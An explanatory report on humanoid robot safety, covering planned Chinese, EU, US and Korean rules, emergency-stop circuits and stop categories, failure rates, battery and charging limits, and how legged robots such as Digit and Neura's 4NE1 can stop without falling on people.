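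Mandatory rules are at an earlier stage. On 2 December 2026, China's industry ministry (MIIT) invited comments on plans to write nine mandatory standards for humanoid robots, in *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026). The notice itself sets no limits, but one of the planned standards concerns mechanical safety and could eventually cap weight, speed or force.

The project that attracted most attention is an ethics standard. It includes a one-click switch that turns off only the robot's emotional mode, though headlines such as *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions* (Stan, 2026) could suggest a kill switch. With that mode off, the robot can still keep walking or keep holding someone. *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, lists the switch beside a ban on encouraging emotional dependence and a rule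 that users must confirm intimate contact. The ministry has allowed 18 months to draft the standard, according to *China prepara límites al "acompañamiento emocional excesivo" de robots humanoides* (ABC Color, 2026), so it may not be ready until mid-2028.

In the EU, the Machinery Regulation sets most of the physical safety rules for robots. The AI Act also requires that people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to halt it safely with a stop button or similar procedure. This requirement applies to a humanoid robot only if the law classifies its AI as high-risk.

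American workplace law gives employers a general duty to protect workers from recognised serious hazards, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission can seek the recall of dangerous products. Neither sets a weight, speed or strength limit for humanoids. The restrictions on Chinese-made robots concern security rather than physical safety.

Like the American states, South Korea sets weight and speed limits for delivery robots. Its law on intelligent robots lets certified outdoor robots of up to 500 kg use sidewalks at up to 15 km/h. The country's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires human oversight of high-impact AI but sets no physical limits.

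### Could the same approach work for humanoids?

Drone law works partly because it limits things regulators can measure. Much of this also applies to humanoid robots, though some of their properties are easier to change after sale than others.

| Property | How to check it at sale | What can change it later |
|---|---|---|
| Weight and height | scale and tape measure | a bigger battery, added tools, a load |
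| Walking speed | timed run | a software update, up to the limit of the motors and gears |
| Energy of a fall | weight and height of the centre of mass | a load, especially one carried high |
| Grip and pushing force | force gauge, in several poses | a software update, new hands |
| Emergency stop | press it and time the halt | wear, a fault, a software update |

A drone designer can compensate for extra weight with a lower speed, but slowing a humanoid's walk does not reduce the energy of its fall. If a lawmaker applied the 80 J limit to all the energy a humanoid releases by toppling, and its centre of mass were at mid-height, its weight in kilograms times its height in metres could not exceed 2 × 80/9.81 ≈ 16.3. A robot as tall as NEO could then weigh only 9.7 kg, about a third of its actual weight. Even Sprout, at 22.7 kg, would have to lose more than 7 kg. This calculation is too strict,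 because a person underneath would absorb only part of the energy, but a limit copied from drones would still rule out most useful humanoids or require a separate test of what a falling robot does to a person.

Drone law also keeps heavier machines away from people, but humanoids are meant to work beside people. Lawmakers could still tie a robot's class to the places where it may work. A short, light humanoid with weak hands might be allowed in any home, and a heavy one only in workplaces with trained staff and room to step back. This would conflict with manufacturers' plans to sell one body for both, but it would give them a reason to build a lighter home version. The limits that define these classes could loosen over time. Virginia raised its weight limit for delivery robots tenfold in three years, and a humanoid limit set without injury data would be just as easy to raise.

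Limits on humanoids in private homes would be harder to enforce than limits on drones or delivery robots. The FAA relies on manufacturers to test their drones and declare that they comply, and a company that modifies a drone beyond what its declaration covers must submit a new declaration. PennDOT authorises the companies that run delivery robots, so it knows which company to contact about a robot. A humanoid in a private home has no comparable operator, and its owner is unlikely to check whether an update has changed its grip strength.

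The EU regulation partly addresses this. Someone who changes a machine after sale, physically or through software, takes on the manufacturer's duties if the change makes it more dangerous. But that rule applies only to changes the manufacturer did not plan, so the original risk assessment has to cover any planned update that makes a robot faster. Under one proposal in China's ethics project, every humanoid would have a unique identifier that nobody can alter. The ministry proposed this for tracing responsibility, but it could also help inspectors. If regulators also required a record of each robot's software version, they could buy or borrow one robot with a new update, measure its speed and force again, and know which others to recall if it failed.

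## How an emergency stop removes power, and what a limited battery adds

A robot's emergency stop button usually opens a low-voltage control circuit rather than interrupting the motor current directly. Other devices then cut power to the motors. Any of these devices can fail, and a stopped robot can still hold enough energy to injure someone.

### One press, from button to standstill

Suppose a worker sees an industrial arm moving towards a colleague. A single action has to be enough to stop it, according to the definition in ISO (2006), an earlier edition of the emergency-stop standard ISO 13850. Leuze, which makes safety sensors, adds that the button must be red on a yellow background so that people recognise it without thinking. The press sets off these steps:

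1. A rigid linkage inside the button pushes two pairs of electrical contacts apart. If a pair has welded together, the force of the hand breaks the weld. The button then latches.
2. Each pair of contacts interrupts its own signal to a safety relay, a small unit that monitors both signals. Larger machines often have a safety controller instead, a programmable computer that tests itself for faults and can handle many buttons, doors and scanners.
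3. The relay or controller switches off a 24-volt signal to the drives, the electronic units that supply the motors.
4. The drives stop feeding the motors the energy they need to produce torque. This function is called safe torque off.
5. The relay or controller also cuts the current to the brakes. An electromagnet normally holds each brake open against springs, so without current the springs clamp it shut.
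6. The arm stays still until someone releases the button, usually by twisting it, then resets the relay and gives a new start command.

Safe torque off removes the motor's torque without disconnecting the drive from its supply. A typical robot motor needs a changing current to keep turning, and the drive produces it by switching transistors on and off thousands of times a second. The drive manufacturer Synapticon's guide *Safe Torque Off (STO) and Safe Brake Control (SBC)* explains that the function blocks these transistors in hardware. The drive in SEW-Eurodrive's *Safety concept* blocks them through two internal channels with fault detection, which replace a contactor (a heavy-duty switch) in the power cable.

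If two transistors fail and let a steady current through, that current can only pull the motor round to its nearest rest position. A motor with ten pairs of magnetic poles turns at most 18 degrees before it gets there. With 10:1 gears, the joint turns at most 1.8 degrees, which moves a hand 0.6 m away by about 2 cm.

The steps also take time. If the relay responds in 20 milliseconds and the brakes need another 60 to close, an arm moving at 1 m/s travels 8 cm before they grip. If a worker takes a second to react, the arm travels another metre.

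### Why a cut wire stops the machine

The button's contacts are normally closed, so current flows through them while the machine runs. The machine stops if anything interrupts this current, whether someone presses the button, cuts the wire or pulls out a connector, or the 24-volt supply fails. If pressing the button switched a current on instead, nobody would notice a broken wire until they pressed the button and nothing happened. *Functional safety of machine controls* (2019), a guide from the IFA, the German accident insurers' institute for occupational safety, lists this de-energisation principle among the measures for controlling failures.

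The drawback is that a loose connector can stop a working machine. A factory then loses some production, but a walking robot could fall.

A short circuit is more dangerous than a cut wire. If a crushed cable presses the two wires of one channel together, current bypasses the open contacts, and the relay receives the same signal as if nobody had pressed the button. The second channel still opens and stops the machine. The relay then detects that only one of its two signals has changed and blocks the reset until someone repairs the fault. Many relays also send a different pattern of brief test pulses down each channel. A pulse that arrives on the wrong channel reveals a short circuit between them, even if nobody has pressed the button.

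### Stop categories 0, 1 and 2

ISO 13850 covers emergency stops whatever energy the machine uses, and ISO refers designers to IEC 60204-1 for the electrical details. IEC 60204-1 defines three stop categories, and the IFA guide matches each with a function built into modern drives.

| Category | Drive function | What happens | Example of use | Accepted as an emergency stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
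| 0 | safe torque off (STO) | the motors lose power at once | a conveyor that friction stops quickly | yes |
| 1 | safe stop 1 (SS1) | the motors brake, then lose power | a fast arm with a heavy load | yes |
| 2 | safe stop 2 (SS2) | the motors brake, then hold their position under power | an arm that pauses while a worker loads a part | no |

A category 0 stop does not depend on the drive to brake, but a machine without separate brakes will coast. A freely rolling cart whose rolling resistance is 2% of its weight would coast about 10 m from 2 m/s, compared with 0.6 m under the powered braking assumed in the earlier table of separation distances. Schneider Electric's drive manual *STO* recommends safe torque off for machines that stop quickly on their own or that endanger nobody while they coast.

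Schneider Electric's *Application Examples STO* describes a category 1 emergency stop in which the safety relay signals the drive to brake immediately, waits for a preset delay, and then triggers safe torque off. The delay has to be longer than the normal braking time, so people have less protection if the drive fails to brake. With a delay of 0.5 seconds, an arm that keeps moving at 1 m/s travels another half metre before it loses power. A more elaborate version of SS1 monitors the deceleration, so it can cut the power early if the arm isn't slowing as it should.

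Category 2 suits routine pauses because the arm can resume at once and its brakes do not wear. The European Union's Machinery Regulation allows such a stop for operational reasons if the control system monitors it. In an emergency, however, the drive or its sensors may be causing the danger, and a category 2 stop relies on them to hold the robot still. If a position sensor fails, the motor may suddenly move with full torque. The IFA lists only STO and SS1 as responses to an emergency stop. *Stop Categories*, a post on the Chinese developer site CSDN, reports that ISO 13850, IEC 60204-1 and the American standard NFPA 79 all rule out category 2 for emergency stops.

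Some products still have a button that appears to work this way. ROBOTIS, a South Korean manufacturer, writes in a robot manual that its emergency stop button halts the drive motors but maintains torque so that the robot does not slide on slopes. If that torque comes from the motors, this is a category 2 stop. The concern about slopes is reasonable, since a robot that rolls downhill after a stop is also dangerous. A spring-applied brake would hold the robot without power, but it adds weight and cost.

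### What performance level d means

At performance level d, a safety function has a probability between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ of failing dangerously in any hour, or roughly one dangerous failure every 114 to 1,140 years of continuous operation. A dangerous failure is one that would keep the stop from working if someone needed it, so most such failures injure nobody.

Dangerous failures add up across a large fleet. If the 100,000 humanoids that China expected to make in 2026 each ran for eight hours a day, they would accumulate 292 million hours a year. Stop functions at level d would fail dangerously between 29 and 292 times a year across that fleet.

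| Level | Probability of a dangerous failure per hour |
|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |

For machines without a standard of their own, designers choose the level by asking how serious an injury could be, how often people are exposed to the danger, and whether a person could avoid it. A danger that could seriously injure people who are often exposed to it requires level e if they can hardly avoid it, and level d if they can. A slow machine gives people time to step away, so a physical speed limit can lower the level its stop circuit needs. According to the IFA, a speed limit imposed by the control system doesn't count, because the control system might fail.

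Two channels are much more reliable than one, but only if the machine detects when one has failed. A channel that lasts 30 years on average before it fails dangerously has a failure rate λ of 1 / (30 × 8,760 hours) ≈ 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is level b. If a second, identical channel works alongside it and nobody ever checks either one, it takes 45 years on average for both to fail. That is only 50% longer, because the machine may run for years on a single working channel.

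Now suppose the machine tests both channels once a day and stops for repair when it finds a fault. It loses the stop function only if both channels fail within the same interval *T* of 24 hours:

rate of losing both channels = λ² × *T* ≈ 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

This is some 10,000 times better than a single channel, but real channels are not fully independent, because heat, damp or a voltage surge can disable both at once. If 2% of failures have such a common cause, they add 0.02 × λ ≈ 7.6 × 10⁻⁸ failures of both channels per hour, over 200 times the rate from independent failures.

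| Arrangement | Dangerous failures per hour | Range it falls in |
|---|---|---|
| One channel, no tests | 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ | b |
| Two channels, no tests | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | c |
| Two independent channels, perfect daily test | 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | better than e |
| The same, with 2% common-cause failures | 7.6 × 10⁻⁸ | e |

Real tests miss some faults, so ISO 13849-1, the standard that defines performance levels, credits common tests with detecting 60%, 90% or 99% of dangerous failures. It also scores measures against common-cause failures, and a design with two channels or a separate test channel must score at least 65 out of 100. Even a good score does not rule out design mistakes, since two identical controllers contain the same software errors. The IFA therefore recommends diversity, such as building the two channels from different hardware. It also warns that running duplicate programs on a single processor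 generally doesn't protect against a hardware fault.

A stop is less reliable than any single part of it because the failure rates of its parts add up. The IFA gives the example of a large machine with 20 emergency stop buttons and 50 drives. A person presses one button and stands in one place, so the designer only needs to add the failure rates of that button, the safety controller and the drives that could hurt someone at the most dangerous spot. In the example, there are three such drives.

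A humanoid gains less from this rule because all its joints are close to anyone it touches. If it has 30 drives and each fails dangerously at a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, the drives alone add up to 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. Each drive meets level e, but the whole robot reaches only level c. A designer could argue that a single faulty joint is less dangerous than 30, but would have to show this in the risk assessment.

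By the usual definition, emergency stops don't need a particular performance level, because they supplement other safeguards. The IFA concludes that the standard should apply to them anyway, since people rely on the button most when those safeguards have failed or been bypassed.

### What can still go wrong after the press

In machines that use contactors, sparks can weld the contacts together and keep the motor connected. Designers put two contactors in series so that one can still open if the other has welded. Each also has a small auxiliary contact rigidly linked to the main ones, so the safety relay can detect whether they have opened. If they haven't, the relay blocks the next start. Safe torque off avoids the problem of welded contacts at the motor, but it leaves several kinds of energy in the machine.

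| Energy left after safe torque off | Example | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Motion | 10 kg moving at 1 m/s | 5 J |
| Height | a 10 kg load, 1 m above the floor | 98 J |
| Springs | the elastic joint described earlier, under load | 1.5 J |
| Capacitors in the drive | 1 millifarad at 600 V | 180 J |
| Compressed air | 1 litre at 6 bar above atmospheric pressure | up to about 760 J |

Gravity pulls a raised arm down as soon as the motors lose torque. Schneider Electric warns that its drive cuts the torque immediately but the holding brake takes time to close. In 60 milliseconds of free fall, a load drops just under 2 cm and reaches 0.6 m/s, and the brake then has to stop it. Kollmorgen's *Safety Concept (S300)* requires an additional mechanical block, such as a motor's holding brake, for any drive with a hanging load. The Machinery Regulation also requires that no moving part or held object falls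 when the power supply fails.

Brakes wear, especially if people use the emergency stop for everyday halts. Many robot brakes are meant to hold a stationary joint, and each stop at speed grinds away some of their lining. Holding the 10 kg load from the section on strength takes 59 N·m at the shoulder. A new brake rated at 100 N·m can do this, but once wear has reduced it to 50 N·m, the arm sinks. To detect wear before that happens, the robot can close the brake, push against it with the motor and check whether the joint moves.

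Springs and air pressure can move a machine even when its motors are off. An arm with a spring to balance its load may jump upwards if someone removes the load. Air pressure can keep a cylinder pushing until a valve releases the air, but releasing it can make a gripper drop what it is holding. A non-return valve traps air in the cylinder so that the gripper keeps its hold. Valves tend to stick if they stay in one position for a long time, because their seals swell or lose lubricant. The IFA recommends switching them regularly, for instance at intervals of less than eight hours. Threehalves' joint locks close when the air escapes, so they need no pressure during the stop.

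Capacitors mainly endanger repair workers. Schneider Electric points out that safe torque off leaves the drive connected to its supply, so touching its terminals can be fatal. Before opening the drive, a technician has to disconnect the supply, wait for the capacitors to discharge and measure the voltage.

Locked brakes can keep a person trapped under a stopped arm. The IFA lists rescuing trapped people as a possible safety function. In its example of a paper-cutting machine, springs push the knife and clamp back up, so the rescue needs no motor. A robot arm may instead have a lever or button that releases its brakes so rescuers can move it by hand. Someone has to support the arm first, or it drops onto the person underneath.

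The restart can be as dangerous as the original movement. Someone may release the button without seeing a colleague still working behind the arm, so the reset control should be outside the danger zone, where the person using it can see the whole zone. According to SEW-Eurodrive's *Safe Torque Off function*, a drive may also restart automatically as soon as its 24-volt signal returns, depending on its settings. If it is set to do so, the rest of the circuit must withhold that signal or the start command until someone deliberately starts the machine.

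### A battery limits time more than force

Designers can also limit the energy supply. A robot with a small battery eventually stops without anyone pressing a button, but it can do a lot of harm first.

A 2 kWh battery, slightly smaller than the one in the 2022 Optimus prototype, holds 2,000 watts × 3,600 seconds = 7.2 million joules. The 80 kg example robot releases 690 joules when it falls, about a ten-thousandth of that. Even at 1% charge, the battery holds as much energy as 100 such falls release.

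Halving the battery's capacity halves the robot's operating time but barely softens a blow. At a typical 200 watt-hours per kilogram, the smaller pack also weighs 5 kg less, so the robot would fall with about 6% less energy.

A small battery limits how long and how far a robot can keep going once nobody controls it. NEO's 842 watt-hour battery lasts 4 hours, so the robot uses about 210 watts (W) on average. On a 50 watt-hour battery, it would run for 14 minutes and could walk about 860 m at 1 m/s. A bystander could wait at a distance for it to stop. But the robot would need charging dozens of times a day, and the smaller battery wouldn't protect a person already within its reach.

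Harm at close range depends more on power, the rate at which the robot can use its energy. The 57 kg robot on Musk's slide carries about 142 J at its top speed of 2.24 m/s. If 500 W goes into its forward motion, reaching that speed takes

142 J / 500 W ≈ 0.3 seconds

The grip of the feet on the floor also limits acceleration, so a real robot would take a little longer. A power limit of 50 W would stretch the acceleration to about 3 seconds, but a walking robot could hardly work on 50 W, which is less than a quarter of NEO's average consumption.

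Limiting the battery's current with a fuse does little to prevent a robot from squeezing someone, because a motor that pushes without moving uses power only to heat its windings. If 20 amperes (A) flow through a motor with a winding resistance of 0.1 ohm, the heat is 20² × 0.1 = 40 W. A 48-volt battery supplies that with less than 1 A, because the drive converts a high voltage and small current into a low voltage and large current. If the motor produces 0.1 N·m per ampere and has 30:1 gears, the joint torque is 60 N·m. A hand 0.6 m from the joint can therefore press with 100 N without blowing a 10 A fuse in the battery cable.

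The current limit therefore has to be at the motor, where current determines torque. Drives usually enforce it in software, though an electronic circuit that trips at a fixed current can back it up. A low limit weakens the robot in the same way a smaller motor would.

### Cables and chargers

A power cable lets people cut a robot's power without approaching it, by pulling the plug or switching off the socket, as long as the robot has no backup battery. A 5 m cable also limits the robot to about 79 m² of open floor, and much less once furniture and doorways get in the way. The cable can trip people, catch on chair legs and unbalance a light robot. A strong robot might tear the cable out, and a two-legged robot would then fall when it lost power, so a robot that has to stay in one area needs a separate restraint or a wall.

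A battery-powered robot doesn't need a power cable, but it is harder to disconnect from its power source. The Machinery Regulation therefore requires mobile machines to have an easily accessible device for disconnecting the battery. Disconnecting the battery cuts off the energy more completely than safe torque off, but someone has to reach the robot to do it.

If a person has to plug the robot in, they decide every few hours whether it keeps running. They can stop it by not recharging it, even if its stop circuit and software have both failed. This is slow, but it doesn't depend on anyone recognising an emergency.

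Automatic charging removes that routine decision. The Robot Report's *Agility Robotics shows off latest advances for Digit humanoid* (2025) lists autonomous docking and a battery that lasts up to four hours among the robot's new features. Agility Robotics also announced a category 1 stop, a safety controller for functions at level d, and emergency stop buttons on the robot and its handheld control at the same time. These give people better ways to stop Digit on purpose, but it no longer stops just because nobody has charged it.

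Companies have a strong commercial reason to let robots dock and charge themselves. Without docking, a warehouse with 100 robots that run for four hours per charge would need up to 600 manual connections a day, and a humanoid may fall if someone forgets to charge it and its battery runs out. The Machinery Regulation's rule on automatic charging covers electrical hazards and collisions on the way to the charger, but it does not require a person to approve the charging.

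A company could keep automatic docking and some of that control by fitting the chargers with a timer that a person has to renew each day. The timer would have to be in a locked cabinet or another room and work without the robot's network. If nobody renewed it, a robot like Digit would run out of energy within about four hours of its last charge. The timer would be much less effective in a home, where a capable humanoid could plug its charger into another socket.

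## Robots that fall when the power is cut

A fixed arm or a cart becomes safer when it loses power, but a two-legged robot in mid-step falls over. To stop it safely, the control system has to keep the motors running until the robot reaches a position it can hold without them.

### Why a walking robot cannot simply switch off

Whether a robot can stand without power depends on its support polygon, the outline around all the points where it touches the ground. Prather and Keller explain that the robot can rest as long as its centre of mass stays above this area. A cart's wheels give it a wide polygon that hardly changes. A standing humanoid's polygon covers both soles and the space between them, but it shrinks to one sole when the robot lifts a foot.

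The centre of mass usually doesn't move far enough sideways to stay above the sole of the supporting foot. Suppose a robot's feet are 10 cm wide and their centres are 20 cm apart. If the centre of mass is midway between them when one foot lifts, it is 5 cm outside the edge of the other foot. The robot is already falling towards the raised foot and has to put that foot down in time to catch itself.

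The section on speed treated the robot as a mass balanced on a thin leg, which engineers call an inverted pendulum. The further the mass has moved from its balance point, the harder gravity pulls it away:

sideways acceleration = offset × *g*/*h*

Here *h* is the height of the centre of mass. If *h* is 0.9 m, an offset of 1 cm grows to about 3 cm in half a second and 14 cm in a second. The robot normally uses its motors to correct the offset, by shifting the pressure under the foot or by stepping, but it can't do either without power.

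If the joints go limp, the knees and hips buckle and the robot drops. Locking them with brakes, as in a fixed arm, makes the robot rigid, but a rigid robot standing on one foot topples. The raised foot may not stop the fall. If that foot is 5 cm off the floor in the example above, the locked robot has to tilt 14 degrees before it touches down, and by then the centre of mass has moved past the foot's outer edge.

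A robot with both feet on the floor can also topple if its joints lock while it is moving. With its feet side by side, its momentum carries it over its toes if it is moving faster than

tipping speed = *d* × √(*g*/*h*)

where *d* is the distance from the centre of mass forward to the toes. For a *d* of 12 cm and an *h* of 0.9 m, this is about 0.4 m/s. The walking speed that China's new standard recommends near people, 0.5 m/s, is already higher. Prather and Keller conclude that engineers must assume a locked pose is unstable.

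A stiff robot 1.75 m tall that starts 3 degrees off balance takes about 1.4 seconds to hit the floor. After the first second it has tilted only about 30 degrees. Someone standing a metre away who takes that second to react has 0.4 seconds left, enough to walk to 1.6 m away, where the robot's head can still reach them.

### Levels of stop behaviour

Prather and Keller's report for the IEEE Humanoid Study Group includes a scale for what a robot does after an emergency stop, a fault or a loss of power. The group offers it as an example for future standards committees.

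| Level | What the robot does | What has to work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | cuts power to all components at once | only the power cut |
| 1 | brakes its joints to absorb its energy | brakes, with or without power |
| 2 | curls up, whatever is around it | power and joint control |
| 3 | senses its surroundings, then plans and makes a move to a safe state | power, sensors and planning software |
| 3-1 | does the same even after the main power source fails | a backup supply as well |
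| 4 | always moves in such a way that a failure or collapse endangers nobody | constant knowledge of where people are |

Level 1 does not require the brakes to lock. The brakes can slip, or the drive can short the motor windings together, and either method turns the robot's energy into heat. The robot then sinks instead of dropping, though it can still tip over on the way down.

Curling up shortens the robot's reach and covers some of its dangerous parts. But a robot at level 2 takes no account of its surroundings, so it could curl up on top of a child who is holding its leg. At level 3 it could move away from the child first, but it would need its cameras, planning program and motors to do so, and a failure in one of them may have started the emergency.

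The backup supply for level 3-1 can be small. Two seconds of movement at 1,000 W takes 2,000 J, or about 0.6 watt-hours, far less than a phone battery holds. With a backup, however, pulling out the main battery no longer stops the robot at once, so a designer has to make the backup run down within seconds or fit a switch that disconnects both supplies.

Level 4 is the most demanding because the robot has to be ready for a collapse at any moment. For example, it could always lean slightly away from the person beside it. This is impossible with people on every side, and difficult when the robot holds out something heavy to someone, because the load pulls it towards them.

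The scale also has a weakness in that it grades a robot by its best possible response, even if the robot sometimes responds at a lower level. A robot rated at level 3 may still drop like one at level 0 if a power cable comes loose. A buyer would learn more from a list of faults and what the robot does after each.

The study group's report also mentions hardware that reduces the danger, such as soft contact points, a low centre of gravity and air bags. In hazardous areas, an overhead gantry could hold the robot up. A gantry works even if the robot's software has crashed, but the robot can only go where the gantry reaches.

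### A controlled stop, step by step

A walking robot might take about two seconds to come to a controlled stop. The figures below are estimates for a robot walking at 0.5 m/s with its centre of mass 0.9 m above the floor.

1. The robot finishes or shortens its step so that the raised foot lands where it can bring the body to rest. If the centre of mass is above the standing foot when the stop signal arrives and the other foot lands 0.2 seconds later, the earlier formula for a recovery step puts this spot about 29 cm ahead. At 1 m/s it would be 59 cm ahead, and the robot might need several steps.
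2. The robot brings its feet level and bends its knees. Lowering the centre of mass to 0.45 m halves the energy of a fall. It also raises the forward tilt at which the robot topples from about 8 to 15 degrees.
3. The robot settles. The controller waits until the sensors show that the body is almost still and that its weight is well inside the support polygon. Kneeling or sitting enlarges the polygon, because more of the body touches the floor.
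4. The brakes close, and only then do the drives remove the motors' torque. In the opposite order, the robot would sag while the brakes were closing.

This is a category 1 stop, but the fixed delay that works for an industrial arm can make a humanoid fall. If the power goes off after two seconds and someone bumps into the robot just before then, it loses power while recovering its balance. The controller could instead wait until the robot has settled, but then a faulty controller could keep the motors running indefinitely after someone has pressed the button.

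A sensible compromise is to cut the power once the robot has settled, or after a fixed maximum time if it hasn't. The robot will sometimes fall when the time runs out, but without a deadline people would have no reliable way to stop a robot whose balance program has malfunctioned.

The movements a robot makes to stop can also hurt someone. Prather and Keller note that most safety standards do not allow a stop to create new hazards, but a humanoid may have to recoil or swing part of its body to stay upright.

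### Balance control becomes part of the safety system

During a controlled stop, the battery, motor drives, sensors, computer and the wiring between them must all keep working. A factory arm can stop even if its main computer has crashed, but a humanoid needs a working balance program until it has settled.

That program also has to run fast. China's new standard on motion control requires a humanoid to update the measurements of its body at least 200 times a second and to recalculate its whole-body movement within 20 milliseconds, Beijing Daily reports. If a robot's centre of mass is 0.9 m high, a balance error can grow by about 7% in 20 milliseconds, by 39% in a tenth of a second and about 27-fold in a second. A computer that has to restart will therefore be too late to prevent a fall.

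Prather and Keller point out that balancing is therefore part of the safety system, but that performance levels describe it poorly. These levels use an hourly failure rate, which suits components that wear out or break. A humanoid can fall while every component works, because the floor is slippery or someone pushes it too hard.

Suppose a humanoid makes one controlled stop in each eight-hour shift and falls in one stop out of 1,000. That is 1.25 × 10⁻⁴ falls per hour, 125 times the upper limit for dangerous failures at level d. To meet the limit, the robot could fall at most once in 125,000 stops. The comparison is strict because many falls would hit nobody, but it shows that well-built electronics alone do not make a stop reliable.

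The study group suggests learning from the car industry, which has a separate standard, ISO 21448, for dangers that arise even when nothing has broken. Among recent research trends, Sárosi also lists control methods that can cope with hardware failures and falls. Evidence that such methods work would have to come from stability tests, which a later section covers.

### The fall zone

Even a robot with a good controlled stop may fall, so people need to know how far away to stay. Prather and Keller describe one possible fall zone, a circle around the robot with a radius equal to the robot's height. The zone changes shape with the robot's velocity. They stress that this is an illustration and not a recommended standard.

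A robot 1.75 m tall could fall anywhere within a circle of 9.6 m², nearly half the area of a 4 by 5 m living room. Nobody could pass the robot in an ordinary corridor without entering this circle. An arm or a load held overhead makes the circle larger.

A moving robot may stumble forward before it falls. After stumbling for one second, a robot that was walking at 1 m/s could land up to 2.75 m ahead. One moving at 5 mph (2.24 m/s) could land 4 m ahead, beyond the 3 m distance Brooks advises people to keep. The zone can be smaller behind the robot, which is unlikely to fall backwards while moving forwards.

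In the study group's example, when someone approaches the zone, a robot keeps both feet on the ground and stands almost still, posed so that if it fell, it would fall away from the person.

A robot that kneels instead has to finish kneeling before a person is close enough for it to fall on them. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 3.2 m in the two seconds a standing robot might need to detect them and kneel. With the 1.75 m fall radius added, the robot has to detect them about 5 m away. It cannot do this if they come round a corner 3 m away, unless sensors elsewhere in the building warn it.

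### How Digit learned to stop

Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes how the company developed the safety system of its humanoid robot, Digit. Up to the third generation, Digit had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot, but this created a new danger because communication problems made Digit fall. The system probably treated a lost signal as a command to stop, as a factory machine does when someone cuts a wire, and stopping apparently cut Digit's power.

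Agility next put a safety controller inside the robot to intervene if the main control software makes a bad decision. It also added the category 1 stop, so that Digit comes to a controlled halt when it loses communication. According to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* (2025), the safety devices communicate through FailSafe over EtherCAT, a protocol for sending safety signals over an industrial data network. A lost message can still interrupt the robot's work but should no longer make it fall.

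Agility concluded that even this was not enough to guarantee the safety of people nearby, and it has kept its deployed robots behind barriers. Melonee Wise, then the company's chief product officer, said at a 2025 trade show that no humanoids were "cooperatively safe", meaning able to share a space with people as long as robot and person don't handle the same objects at the same time (Tech Briefs, 2025). Working on the same object together would require what she called "collaborative safety".

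Wise also explained that the methods used for warehouse carts do not solve the problem, because carts keep people safe by stopping before they touch anything, and a humanoid has to touch things to do its job. Its controller therefore has to distinguish a box it should pick up from a person it should avoid, and keep the robot balanced in both cases.

Agility unveiled Digit 5, its fifth-generation robot, in September 2026. The company says the robot continuously watches for people and responds by avoiding them, stopping or sitting down. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. Agility's technology chief, Pras Velagapudi, said the response depends on the kind of human presence the robot detects.

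Kneeling early helps because the robot is already low if its power fails later. But it must first detect the person, and an onboard Nvidia computer runs that detection, so Digit's safety near people now depends partly on AI software. If the software fails to detect someone and the power then fails, the robot can fall on them from its full height. Agility's statements are the manufacturer's own claims, and a promotional video cannot show how often the detection fails.

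The method also reduces the robot's working time. If kneeling and getting up again took 10 seconds and people came close 200 times in a shift, the robot would lose about 33 minutes. Avoiding people or standing still would usually be quicker, which may be why Agility gives Digit several responses.

### Neura's inward collapse and Dexmate's wheels

Other manufacturers try to change how the robot falls, or build robots without legs. Michele Silva of the safety engineering firm Reynolds & Moore warned that a humanoid that loses power "can fall over and crush you". Humanoid makers say they know of no one their robots have seriously injured or killed, according to Mint. This is weak evidence of safety, because few humanoids have worked close to people and the machines are getting heavier.

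The German company Neura Robotics makes 4NE1, a two-legged robot that weighs 176 lb (80 kg). Its founder, David Reger, told Mint that if the robot detects a problem, such as a knee that stops responding, it first tries to recover its balance. If that fails, he said, it collapses onto itself like an imploding building.

If this works, it greatly reduces the area in danger, from 9.6 m² for a robot that topples at its full height of 1.75 m to 1.1 m² for one that folds up within 0.6 m of its centre. The collapse still releases considerable energy. Lowering the centre of mass of an 80 kg robot from 0.9 m to 0.3 m releases about 470 J, and the joints would have to absorb much of it. A toddler or a pet at the robot's feet would be in more danger than someone standing a metre away.

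Reger's claim is doubtful for some of the faults it is meant to cover. A limp knee may let the leg fold, but a knee that jams straight acts as a prop and can tip the robot sideways. A robot walking at 1 m/s would also travel another 35 cm forward as it dropped, even in free fall.

Dexmate, a company in the San Francisco Bay Area, puts its robots on wheeled bases so that they stay upright when the power is cut. Co-founder Yuzhe Qin said that the battery and electronics sit in the base, which keeps the centre of mass low, and promised, "It will not fall." That is believable for a power failure on a level floor but too strong as a general promise, since Hello Robot warns that even its wheeled robot can topple at a bump or a stair. Dexmate's robots also have long arms for reaching warehouse racks, and holding a heavy load high and far out makes tipping more likely.

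Wheeled robots also cannot handle stairs or rough ground. Noble Machines therefore keeps the legs on its humanoid, which it is designing for construction sites, mines and other rugged places. Its chief executive, Wei Ding, argues that the robot improves safety by taking over work near toxic chemicals and heavy machinery. This argument is fair where the robot works alone, but it does not address the risk to people who have to work beside it.

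### The coming ISO standard

ISO is drafting a safety standard for robots that could fall without power. The draft, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* (ISO/CD 25785-1), covers industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. A second part will cover how companies install and use these robots.

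The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It does not cover robots for homes or other non-industrial places, or robots whose speed and direction are controlled solely by an operator. It could cover Digit in a factory, but not NEO in a living room or Threehalves under remote control. A robot that drives itself some of the time would not be exempt just because an operator sometimes takes over.

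For household robots, ISO points to other standards such as ISO 13482, which covers personal care robots. That standard requires designers to minimise the risk of overturning or falling, but refers them to stability tests for wheelchairs, as Prather and Keller point out. Those tests do not cover machines that balance actively and take steps. Homes, where a falling humanoid is most likely to hit a toddler, are therefore outside the new standard and poorly covered by ISO 13482.

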